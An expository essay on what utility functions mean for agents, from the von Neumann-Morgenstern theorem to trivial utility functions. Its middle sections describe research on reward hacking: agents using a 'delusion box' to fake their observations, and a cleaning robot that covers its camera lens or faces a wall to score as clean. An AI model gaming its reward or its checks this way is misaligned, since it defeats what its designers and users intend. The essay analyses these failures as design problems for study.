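# What a Utility Function Is for an Agent

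## What is a utility function, and what do its numbers mean?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The idea grew out of the study of gambling. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a sensible person judges a bet by the utility of the money at stake rather than the amount. Economists and philosophers later built much of their formal theory of choice on this idea, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it to state what a machine is supposed to bring about.

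We need to know what a utility function's numbers mean before we can judge an account that has become common in writing about AI. According to this account, utility functions belong to a certain class of agents and not to computer programs in general. A utility function can score anything, and it works by reinforcing behaviour that leads to high scores. Somebody must specify one even for a program that rewrites its own code.

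### Terms

A program is a set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs, whether or not it pursues a goal. Payroll software and chess engines are both programs. An agent is a system that perceives and acts, choosing its actions for the results it expects. People are agents, and machines can be too.

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In chess, it includes where every piece stands, whose turn it is, and who may still castle. A history is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations up to some time, such as every move a chess player has made and every reply. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation or after each history, such as a table with one move for every chess position. An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are about. For a chess player, it may be just a win, a draw or a loss, while for another agent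 it may be a state of the whole world or an entire history.

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. A sacrifice that wins the game six times in ten and loses it otherwise is a lottery. A certain outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

### Expected utility and the ice-cream example

To compare risky actions, one averages. The expected utility of an action $A$, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is

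$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, then add. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

*Utility function*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an agent whose utility function assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. A coin toss between chocolate and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, which is less than the 5 for vanilla, so the agent chooses vanilla. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility is 5.6, so the agent takes the gamble.

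On the common short account, a positive utility means the agent wants something, a negative utility means it wants to avoid it, and zero means it is indifferent. You can test this quickly by subtracting 6 from every utility in the example. The last column of the table shows a different change, with every number doubled and then increased by 1.

| | Original | Minus 6 | Doubled, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
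| No ice cream | 0 | −6 | 1 |
| Vanilla for certain | 5 | −1 | 11 |
| Chocolate for certain | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| 50% chocolate, 50% none | 4 | −2 | 9 |
| 70% chocolate, 30% none | 5.6 | −0.4 | 12.2 |

In every column the 70% gamble beats vanilla and vanilla beats the coin toss. Vanilla has a negative utility in the middle column, and the agent goes on choosing it over the toss, and over nothing, exactly as before. In the last column even going without ice cream has a positive number, though the agent likes it no better. So "positive is good, negative is bad" is a convention about where zero lies. It can be a handy one: somebody who sets the present situation at zero can read the sign as "better than now" or "worse than now". But the person who writes down the numbers picks that baseline, and the agent's choices do not. (The zero point does matter in one kind of learning problem, where the agent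 collects a number at every step and can influence how many steps there will be.)

The general rule is that any function of the form

$$U' = aU + b, \qquad a > 0$$

describes the same agent as $U$. The probabilities in a lottery add up to one, so the change turns every expected utility $EU$ into $a\,EU + b$, and no two lotteries trade places. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation and say that the utility function is unique "up to" such a transformation. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, draws the consequence that features which do not survive the change, the zero point among them, are not real facts about the agent's utilities. Nor is there an answer to how much utility an agent gathered over its life, since doubling the scale doubles the answer.

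The relative sizes of the gaps, however, are the same on every scale. In all three columns, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. This ratio means that, whichever scale is used, the agent is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a gamble with a 5/8 (62.5%) chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing.

### Order and distance

An ordinal utility function records only how an agent ranks outcomes, so its numbers can change without affecting its meaning as long as their order stays the same. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness works this way. Topaz, at 8, scratches talc, at 1, but the numbers don't mean that topaz is eight times as hard. In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also carry information.

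Choices under risk require a cardinal utility function, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Someone about to take a walk faces a 60% chance of rain. If they take an umbrella, they stay dry but have to carry it. If they leave it at home, they get soaked if it rains and enjoy an unburdened walk if it doesn't. When the soaking has a utility of 0, the umbrella 5 and the unburdened walk 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. When the utilities are 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4, even though the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

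Observing that an agent prefers one option to another doesn't show how large the gap in utility is. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern approached this problem through the history of temperature. When people could tell only that one body felt warmer than another, temperature was an ordinal quantity. Thermometers then settled the relative sizes of the gaps but left the zero and the unit open, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can coexist. Thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory settles the relative sizes of gaps in utility, as thermometers did for temperature, but they expressly did not try to fix an absolute zero or an absolute unit.

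Gambles can measure differences in how much someone values things, much as a thermometer measures differences in temperature. Suppose, in their example, that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. They can choose either a cup of coffee or a glass that will contain tea or milk, depending on a coin toss. Taking the coffee shows that the step from milk up to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee up to tea. This comparison only requires asking which of two options the person would rather have, not how intensely they like either one.

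### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem generalizes the trick with the coffee. It concerns an agent with preferences among lotteries, and its modern form has four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
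- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. The 62.5% gamble on chocolate is such a mixture. The axiom rules out prizes so splendid that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, with the same probability, does not change which of them the agent prefers. An agent that prefers vanilla to nothing must also prefer a toss between vanilla and chocolate to a toss between nothing and chocolate.

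If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility under $u$ is higher, and $u$ is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The converse holds as well, since any agent that maximizes the expectation of some function satisfies the axioms. (Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent has to satisfy them.)

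The proof comes close to giving a procedure for assigning utilities, which can be illustrated with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff 1 and Amsterdam 0, then ask the traveller what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

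Suppose a lottery gives equal chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller is indifferent to replacing Bangkok with its equivalent, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery then gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to one between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the traveller prefers whichever gives the higher chance of Cardiff. The expected-utility formula also gives 3/8 for this lottery: 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

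The axioms don't mention expectations, yet an agent that satisfies them maximizes expected utility, which can look like a cheat. Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised this suspicion themselves and asked whether a person might get some pleasure or displeasure from the mere act of taking a chance. Their axioms rule this out, because an agent that satisfies them treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble just like a single gamble with the same overall odds. They replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". This definition limits what anyone can do with the theorem, because the number 5 for vanilla summarizes the agent's choices among gambles and isn't an independent discovery that predicts them.

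The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences. It does not show that the agent contains the function, computes it or consults it before acting. Buchak notes that the function can be entirely opaque to the agent whose preferences it represents. Several philosophers cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one, because the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent has incoherent beliefs and does not maximize expected utility. Something beyond the preferences would have to favour one description over the other. Some philosophers think utility corresponds to a real psychological quantity, perhaps strength of desire, while others regard it as only a convenient way to write preferences down, and the mathematics is compatible with either view.

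Determining the function also takes a great many preferences. According to Arbital, the three options in the ice-cream example would stay in the same order if chocolate had a utility of 8.1. Any value from about 7.2 to just under 10 would give that order. If an agent satisfies the axioms, an observer who has seen it make a handful of choices has only narrowed the possible functions to a range.

In the theorem, the agent knows the probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage considered an agent that does not, such as a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelet without knowing if the egg is rotten. As Buchak explains, Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that is again unique up to a positive affine transformation.

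### What the numbers do not measure

An outcome's utility need not be proportional to its value in money. In another of Arbital's examples, most people would choose a certain $1,000,000 over an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $5 more on average. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1,000,000 and 1.2 for $2,000,010 describe such a person well, and give the gamble an expected utility of only 0.6, compared with 1 for the certain million. These numbers already account for the diminishing value of extra money, so it makes no sense to add that utility itself has diminishing returns. If one gain has a million times the utility of another, the agent would give up the smaller gain for any chance of the larger one better than one in a million. Few people who claim to value something a million times as much as an ordinary pleasure would give up the pleasure for such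 a chance.

Utility is not a measure of pleasure here, though Bentham and Mill used the word that way. An agent can assign its highest number to the rescue of a stranger, even if the rescue would bring it no pleasure.

The safest reading of a gap between utilities, such as the one between 5 and 8, is that it reflects the odds at which the agent would switch from one option to the other. Whether it also measures how strongly the agent wants things is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such gaps in terms of strength of preference, but some of the people who shaped the theory objected to that reading. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage warned against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older notion of utility in situations without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".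 They had good reason to be cautious, because a person may turn down the two-million-dollar gamble either because a second million would bring them little or because they dislike risk, and the same function fits their choices in both cases.

Preferences alone also don't let us compare utilities between agents. Two travellers may have identical preferences over the three cities and every lottery among them, even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Each traveller's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and nothing in their preferences connects the two scales, so a utility of 10 for one doesn't represent the same amount of anything as a utility of 10 for the other.

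### Other things that people call a utility function

So far, "utility function" has meant a mathematical description of an agent's preferences. This description has no location in the agent, just as the equation of a planet's orbit has no location in the planet. But programmers and writers on AI also use the term for things that do have a location, and for a few other things.

An engineer may use "utility function" to mean a separate module of code, such as one that scores chess positions for the rest of the program to use in picking a move. Engineers can inspect and replace this module. Its numbers may also have a meaning that numbers in the theory lack. For example, if other code makes the engine accept a draw whenever the score is below zero, subtracting 6 from every score will change how the engine plays.

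A neural network that maps positions straight to moves may have no separate part that evaluates positions. Whatever leads it to favour some positions over others can be spread across the same millions of numerical settings that let it register where the pieces are. People sometimes call this the network's utility function too, though nobody can extract it and read it.

The phrase can also refer to a signal used only during training, usually called reward. The developers give the network 1 for each game it wins and 0 for each it loses, and a training procedure adjusts the network so that it wins more often. After training, the developers can switch the signal off, and the program can still play.

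Finally, "utility function" can be an observer's way of describing a system. A spectator who says that a chess engine values its bishops above its knights is predicting which piece it will give up, and the prediction may be excellent even if no line of code scores a bishop. Three statements can therefore all be true of a network that learned chess from its wins and losses: its developers trained it on a utility function, a spectator can describe its play with one, and its code has no module that computes one.

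## Does a utility function score the world, or the agent's picture of it?

In the formula for expected utility, $U$ takes an outcome and returns a number. A chess program can read the outcome off the board, because the board is its whole world. A robot that works in a building has no direct access to the state of its world. It has only its sensor data, a record of its actions, and whatever model it has built from the two. Whoever writes its utility function has to decide what the function takes as input, and two robots that differ only in this choice can behave very differently.

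### Four possible inputs

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) distinguishes the environment's state $x$ from the observation the agent receives, $o = f_p(x)$, where $f_p$ is a perceptual filter. Two different states can yield the same observation. The paper defines utility on sequences of states and treats it as external to the agent; the designer uses it to judge the agent. An agent that does its own scoring has no access to $x$, so it needs some other input.

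| Input | Notation | For a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | $U(x)$ | Dirt on the floor |
| History | $u(h)$, with $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$ | The record of moves made and images received |
| Observations alone | $g(o_1, \dots, o_t)$ | Dirt in the camera image |
| Features of a learned model | $u_q(h, z)$, with $q$ the model and $z$ the values of its hidden variables | Dirt in the robot's model of the floor |

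Suppose the robot looks after ten tiles and its utility is minus the number of dirty ones. The robot can see three dirty tiles. It can scrub them, or it can cover its lens with its cleaning cloth. The last row of the next table shows the situation an hour after it chooses the cloth. By then, ordinary dust has dirtied one more tile, as the robot's model predicted, and a visitor has spilled flour on two others.

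| | Floor | Camera image | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dirty tiles in view | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| After scrubbing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lens covered, an hour later | −6 | 0 | −4 |

In normal use the three scores agree, so watching the robot scrub wouldn't show which one its designers had given it. Once the cloth is on, a robot scored on the image gets a perfect score for a second's work. The cloth doesn't raise the score of a robot scored on its model, because the model still contains three dirty tiles and predicts more. That score also differs from the floor's, because the model doesn't include the flour.

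Designers who score the whole history can try to fix the camera version by subtracting points for covering the lens. The robot might then park facing a white wall instead. A robot that maximizes its score will look for the easiest trick the designers forgot to penalize.

A function of states isn't useless to an agent that can't see them. The agent can average over the states that its history leaves possible:

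$$u(h) = \sum_x P(x \mid h)\,U(x)$$

This turns a function of states into a function of histories, with the agent's beliefs in between. Histories are therefore a very wide domain. Some functions of history look only at the camera image, and others first work out what the floor is probably like. (Still others reward one exact sequence of actions and nothing else, which makes them fit any program whatever.)

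### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Covering the lens is a simple example. In the paper's formal version, part of each action is a program $d$. The environment produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At the start, $d$ returns every observation unchanged.

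They place four agents in front of the box. All four plan by averaging over possible futures, and they differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh early results against late ones.

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward.
- The goal-seeking agent gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value.
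- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent scores higher the more candidate environments its history has ruled out.

For the reinforcement-learning agent the argument takes two lines. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$, since the box can deliver a reward of 1 forever. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1 - p)$. The first quantity exceeds the second when

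$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects to earn half the maximum reward without the box will thus switch to using it by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and exploration can make it arbitrarily sure. The goal-seeking agent will switch at an even lower probability. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box and the box can display the right observations in three, any probability above $2^{-7}$, which is itself less than 1%, is enough. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show monotonous observations because it can predict them without error.

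The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for a box that lets it compose its own observations. It can learn from those observations that the box exists, but they don't help it rule out anything else. To learn more, it has to observe the world beyond the box.

Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs, and the last one concerns a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that already knows its true environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent "behaves as designed" in the sense that its designers wanted an agent that learns, and it does. It would not suit someone who wants a clean floor, because it would have no reason to scrub a tile once it could learn nothing more from it.

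Faking its own reward does not make an agent harmless. A reinforcement-learning agent can do this while still receiving true information about everything else. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Under simplifying conditions, the best policy for a reward-seeker with a delusion box is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because once the reward is faked, nothing else in the world affects its score.

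### Scoring a learned model

All three agents that fall for the box have utility functions that depend on the world only through observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers from its history the most probable program that could have produced it:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, higher for shorter programs. Calling the winner $q$, the agent then scores what is going on inside it, weighting each possible course $z$ of the model's hidden variables by its probability:

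$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

The robot's actions matter in the first step because its history records that it draped the cloth over the lens. A model that has learned that cloths block lenses will not infer from a dark image that the floor is clean. Hibbard makes this point formally, showing that if actions are removed from the history, the agent can no longer account for having blinded itself.

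One of his two worked examples shows why such an agent would want to keep observing its environment. The environment contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time its previous action matched the variable, and it can switch on a delusion box that shows it anything it likes. If it watches the variable, it is certain of the value on three steps in every four and guesses on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. With the box on, it guesses every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. The same reasoning applies in his other example, where the agent can never directly observe the variable that counts and has to estimate it by watching two related variables.

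The incentive depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully deterministic environment, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model has no further need of observations, and nothing in its utility function would keep it from covering the lens. Two small examples are also a long way from a general proof, which he acknowledges. (He does prove, under stated assumptions, that an agent of this kind would not choose to rewrite its utility function.)

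Scoring the agent's model has a drawback. The designers have to write the utility function before the model exists, so they must describe what they care about in a way that the agent can later match to something it has learned. They might describe "dirt" with photographs and a written definition. Hibbard separates three situations. In chess, the designers know the environment completely and can write the function directly. In the physical world, they know enough to supply descriptions. If they know nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. He expects descriptions to work for machines that act in the physical world, but a description can fail to match anything in the learned model, or match several things at once. A robot whose photographs of dirt all showed dark smudges may well attach its utility function to shadows.

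### When the model's concepts change

Even a good match may not last, because an agent that keeps learning may replace the concepts its utility function refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that make up the world in a model. In the paper's example, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the old utility function loses its input.

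He proposes translating states of the new ontology $O_1$ into states of the old ontology $O_0$, so that the old utility function can still score them. If the old function is $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ and the translation is $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$, then $U \circ \phi$ scores the new states. He chooses $\phi$ by comparing the two models' predictions. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and for what the agent expects to see. A computer can search for the pair of translations with the smallest total error.

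He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best translation found in ten runs maps each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and the new middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The translated function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, which is the answer most people would have given.

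That goal was easy to translate because the change left the right end intact. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would assign a utility of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. The old goal doesn't determine whether 0.5 is correct for the middle cell. The method is also limited to small models with finitely many states, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc.

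An agent scored on observations avoids this problem because its sensors deliver the same kinds of signal whatever theory it holds. De Blanc considers this solution but rejects it because builders care about changes in the world, and an observed signal is only a proxy for them. Observations give the designer an input that stays the same through every change of theory, but a cloth over a sensor can falsify them.

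### Utilities without complete worlds

One option is to define utility on the world at its most fundamental level, whatever that turns out to be. Abram Demski (2020) calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function from worlds to numbers that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. If the agent cares about beauty, and worlds consist of quarks, the utility function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

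Demski mainly objects to the requirement that a utility function be computable. Suppose you get a utility of 10 for pressing a button on any day you like, and −10 if you never press it. A world is then an endless string of digits, one per day, with a 1 on the day you press the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can return 10 as soon as it reaches a 1. If the string is all zeros, the program reads forever, because no finite stretch of zeros shows that a 1 will never come. The preference is easy to understand, but no computable function of complete worlds expresses it.

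His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory utilities attach to events, meaning things that might be true, such as "the kitchen is clean at noon". The theory has no need for complete worlds underneath. It requires that the utility of an event be the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. For two events $A$ and $B$ that can't both happen,

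$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.4 to a clean kitchen with a calm cat, worth 8, and 0.1 to a clean kitchen with a frightened cat, worth 2. A clean kitchen is then worth 6.8. The robot can divide either case further, for example by whether a window was open, but it never has to reach a complete description.

An agent can also easily compute its expected utility in the button example, even though the utility of the whole endless string is not computable. It might start with a probability of 0.1 that it will never press the button, and spread the other 0.9 over the coming days, with half of it on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 8. This would fall to about 0.6 after three days without a press and to about −5.6 after five, though such an agent would press the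 button at once. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

A critical review posted with the essay accepts that changing ontologies are a real problem but finds the proposed solution incomplete, because it doesn't specify what language the events are written in or how an agent revises their utilities as it learns. The reviewer also doubts that the button example generalizes. Suppose a randomly chosen program runs, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. An algorithm can compute the chance of a press on any given day, but not the chance that the button is ever pressed.

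The objection about computability succeeds. The review also seems right about ontology, since an agent that has utilities for events about atoms is no better off when its theory no longer includes atoms. But one can reject reductive utility and keep a utility function. The designers can define the robot's function on tiles and dirt, and use physics only to describe in more detail how tiles and dirt behave.

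### AIXI with utilities other than reward

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised in 2000, is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can earn more on average under that weighting, though others can earn more in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI. It is also the kind of reward-seeker that uses the delusion box, which is a reason to ask what happens when the reward in its formula is replaced with something else.

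In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function on histories, both endless ones and ones that break off. The histories that break off cause the difficulty. AIXI's candidate environments are programs, some of which stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude all of those beforehand. The probabilities of a history's possible continuations can therefore add up to less than the probability of the history itself. For example, a history may have probability 0.5 while its two possible continuations have probability 0.2 each, which leaves 0.1 unaccounted for.

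With rewards, the standard formula counts what the agent has received so far, which amounts to treating the missing 0.1 as a chance of death, with no reward afterwards. For general utilities, someone has to choose how to interpret the missing probability. If it is a chance of death, the utility function must also score histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one can equally read it as ignorance, so that it might belong to any continuation. They then have the agent assume the worst continuation, using the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility among all the probability distributions that the agent's beliefs allow.

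The choice of reading can change which policy is best. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but each time has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$. On the death reading, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a break is a run of the smallest possible rewards, which in this environment are 1. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy, so an agent that assumes the worst about what follows a break takes the risk.

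Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree with each other and with AIXI's standard formula when rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. They also show that a best policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. If the agent can collect a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ by acting at step $t$, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. The utility function in Demski's button example is also discontinuous, since a press after a million days is worth 10 and no press is worth −10. Its best policy is to press now, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary.

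Finally, Wyeth and Hutter show that if the utility function is continuous and a computer can approach its values from below, then a computer can also approach the worst-case expected utility from below, though there may never be a way to tell how close it has come. This can fail on the death reading, for instance when rewards may be negative. That somewhat favours the ignorance reading, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

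In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the work, Wyeth describes it as an early conference paper that lacks complete proofs and does not address the problem of writing a utility function that is both safe and useful. The theorem about best policies does not depend on what the function rewards. A discounted count of clean-looking camera images is continuous, so a best policy exists for that robot too, and the robot may well start by using the cloth.

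## Does every program have a utility function?

In *On utility functions*, a newcomer to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, why people there talk about programs as always optimizing some utility function. The newcomer also asked whether a theorem supports this, and whether it covers programs that change their own code or run on a quantum computer. One reader answered with a flat no, saying that utility functions belong to "(a certain class of) agents". Another agreed that many programs optimize nothing, but added that you can describe almost anything as optimizing a sufficiently artificial function.

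The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from preferences among lotteries, which payroll software doesn't come with, so the theorem doesn't settle whether every program has a utility function. Another argument covers anything that turns inputs into outputs, including payroll software and thermostats.

### Dewey's construction

Daniel Dewey gave the argument in an early version of *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper on the design of extremely capable agents. He compared reward maximizers, such as AIXI, with observation-utility maximizers, which choose their actions by the expected value of a utility function on histories. He argued that reward maximizers share a tendency to seize control of whatever delivers the reward. He wanted to find a common pattern of behaviour among observation-utility maximizers too, but concluded that there can't be one, because every agent belongs to the class.

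To see why, take any program $p$ that picks each action from the history so far. Write $h_{<k}$ for the history before step $k$, so that the program's action at that step is $p(h_{<k})$. Then define

$$U_p(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = p(h_{<k}) \text{ at every step } k \text{ of } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In any environment, whatever it observes, the program takes the actions $p$ would take, so its history scores 1. That is the highest possible score, so the program maximizes $U_p$. A policy that departs from $p$ with probability 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.8. Every optimal policy therefore acts exactly as $p$ does in all situations it reaches with nonzero probability.

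A thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. If it reads 17 and switches the heating on, then reads 20 and switches it off, the history scores 1. If it leaves the heating on at 20, the history scores 0. If the boiler is broken and the room cools from 17 degrees to 5 while the thermostat keeps sending its "on" signal, the history still scores 1, because the function gives no weight to warmth.

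The newcomer's harder cases mostly fit too. A program that rewrites its own code is still a rule from histories to actions, provided that what it writes depends only on its history. Suppose instead that a program tosses a coin at every step to decide between left and right. A function that gives 1 to every history makes this program optimal, but it also makes a program that always goes left optimal. No other function could make the coin-tosser the only optimal program, because the expected utility of a random mixture of policies is a weighted average of the expected utilities of those policies, and an average can't exceed its largest member. So a randomizing program can be a maximizer, but it can't be the only one unless the history records each toss as an observation before the program acts on it.

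So if "has a utility function" means only that the program maximizes some function on histories, the newcomer's theorem is true, and its proof takes a few lines.

### What a universal description is good for

Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence who had earlier published much the same proof, thought the result was important. He argued that a utility function written in a general-purpose programming language can represent any pattern of responses a computer can produce. The function assigns a number to each output the machine could give next, based on the machine's inputs and internal state, and the machine gives the output with the highest number. He applied this to robot vacuum cleaners and thermostats. For a thermostat made from a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature, the function assigns the highest number to the bend that the current temperature produces.

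Tyler thought this was useful in practice because it lets us describe companies, animals and machines in the same terms and compare them. Separating a system's utility function from its beliefs also shows which part of the system stays fixed, which part the environment changes, and what future the system is steering towards. He compared the framework to the Turing machine, an abstract model of computation that is useful even though you can describe a particular computer without it. When a critic called the result a tautology, Tyler replied that Pythagoras's theorem is one too.

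That comparison fails because Pythagoras's theorem gives you the third side of a right-angled triangle when you know only the other two, whereas you have to run $p$ to find out which action $U_p$ favours. As a critic of Dewey's proof pointed out, a machine that maximizes $U_p$ first works out the program's action, then labels it 1, then performs the action with that label. You could delete the labelling and the machine would behave the same. Tyler answered that without the labelling it wouldn't be a utility maximizer, and the proof would fail. He was right about the proof, but he didn't address the critic's point, which was about whether the utility function explains anything.

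One of the people who replied to the newcomer named such a function after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn door and then draws a target around the bullet hole. It is usually called a trivial utility function. Anyone with the program's code can write down $U_p$ and use it to predict every future action, but only because $U_p$ contains a copy of the code. Someone who has only watched a hundred actions can write down a function that gives 1 to all of them, but this doesn't determine the next action, because the function can be extended to give a higher value either to switching the heating on or to switching it off.

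Tyler also argued that people take an interest in each other's motives because motives help them predict behaviour. Another commenter explained why this works for people but not for thermostats. A person can do an enormous number of things in the next hour, and learning that she wants to catch a flight rules out most of them. A thermostat can do only two things, and its rule already determines which one it does at each temperature, so learning its goal would not rule out anything more.

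Universality isn't a reason to prefer utility functions to other descriptions either, since a long table with one action for each history also represents any program. Tyler himself argued that builders could make a reward maximizer produce any finite series of actions, as long as it doesn't destroy itself, by choosing its reward function and giving it suitable false memories.

The construction works for any object, not just programs. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. A rock, for example, maximizes lying where it is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the same point with a creature that merely twitches. The comment distinguishes the claim that everything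 trivially maximizes some function from the claim that if modelling a thing as a maximizer is a good idea for you, its behaviour will look goal-directed to you. The second claim doesn't apply to a rock, because modelling it as a maximizer isn't useful.

The problem with a trivial function such as $U_p$ is where it comes from, not that it takes only the values 0 and 1. A gambler who cares only about winning also has a utility function with two values. One critic argued that trivial functions are not utility functions at all, because the values of a von Neumann–Morgenstern function must fill a whole interval. The expected utilities of lotteries do fill the interval, since a 30% chance of a history that scores 1 is worth 0.3, but the outcomes themselves may have only two values.

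The remedy is to choose the function before looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as a reader argued in the discussion of another LessWrong post, *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, compared utilities assigned by language models with their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. A trivial function written after seeing the answers would have scored 100% whatever they were.

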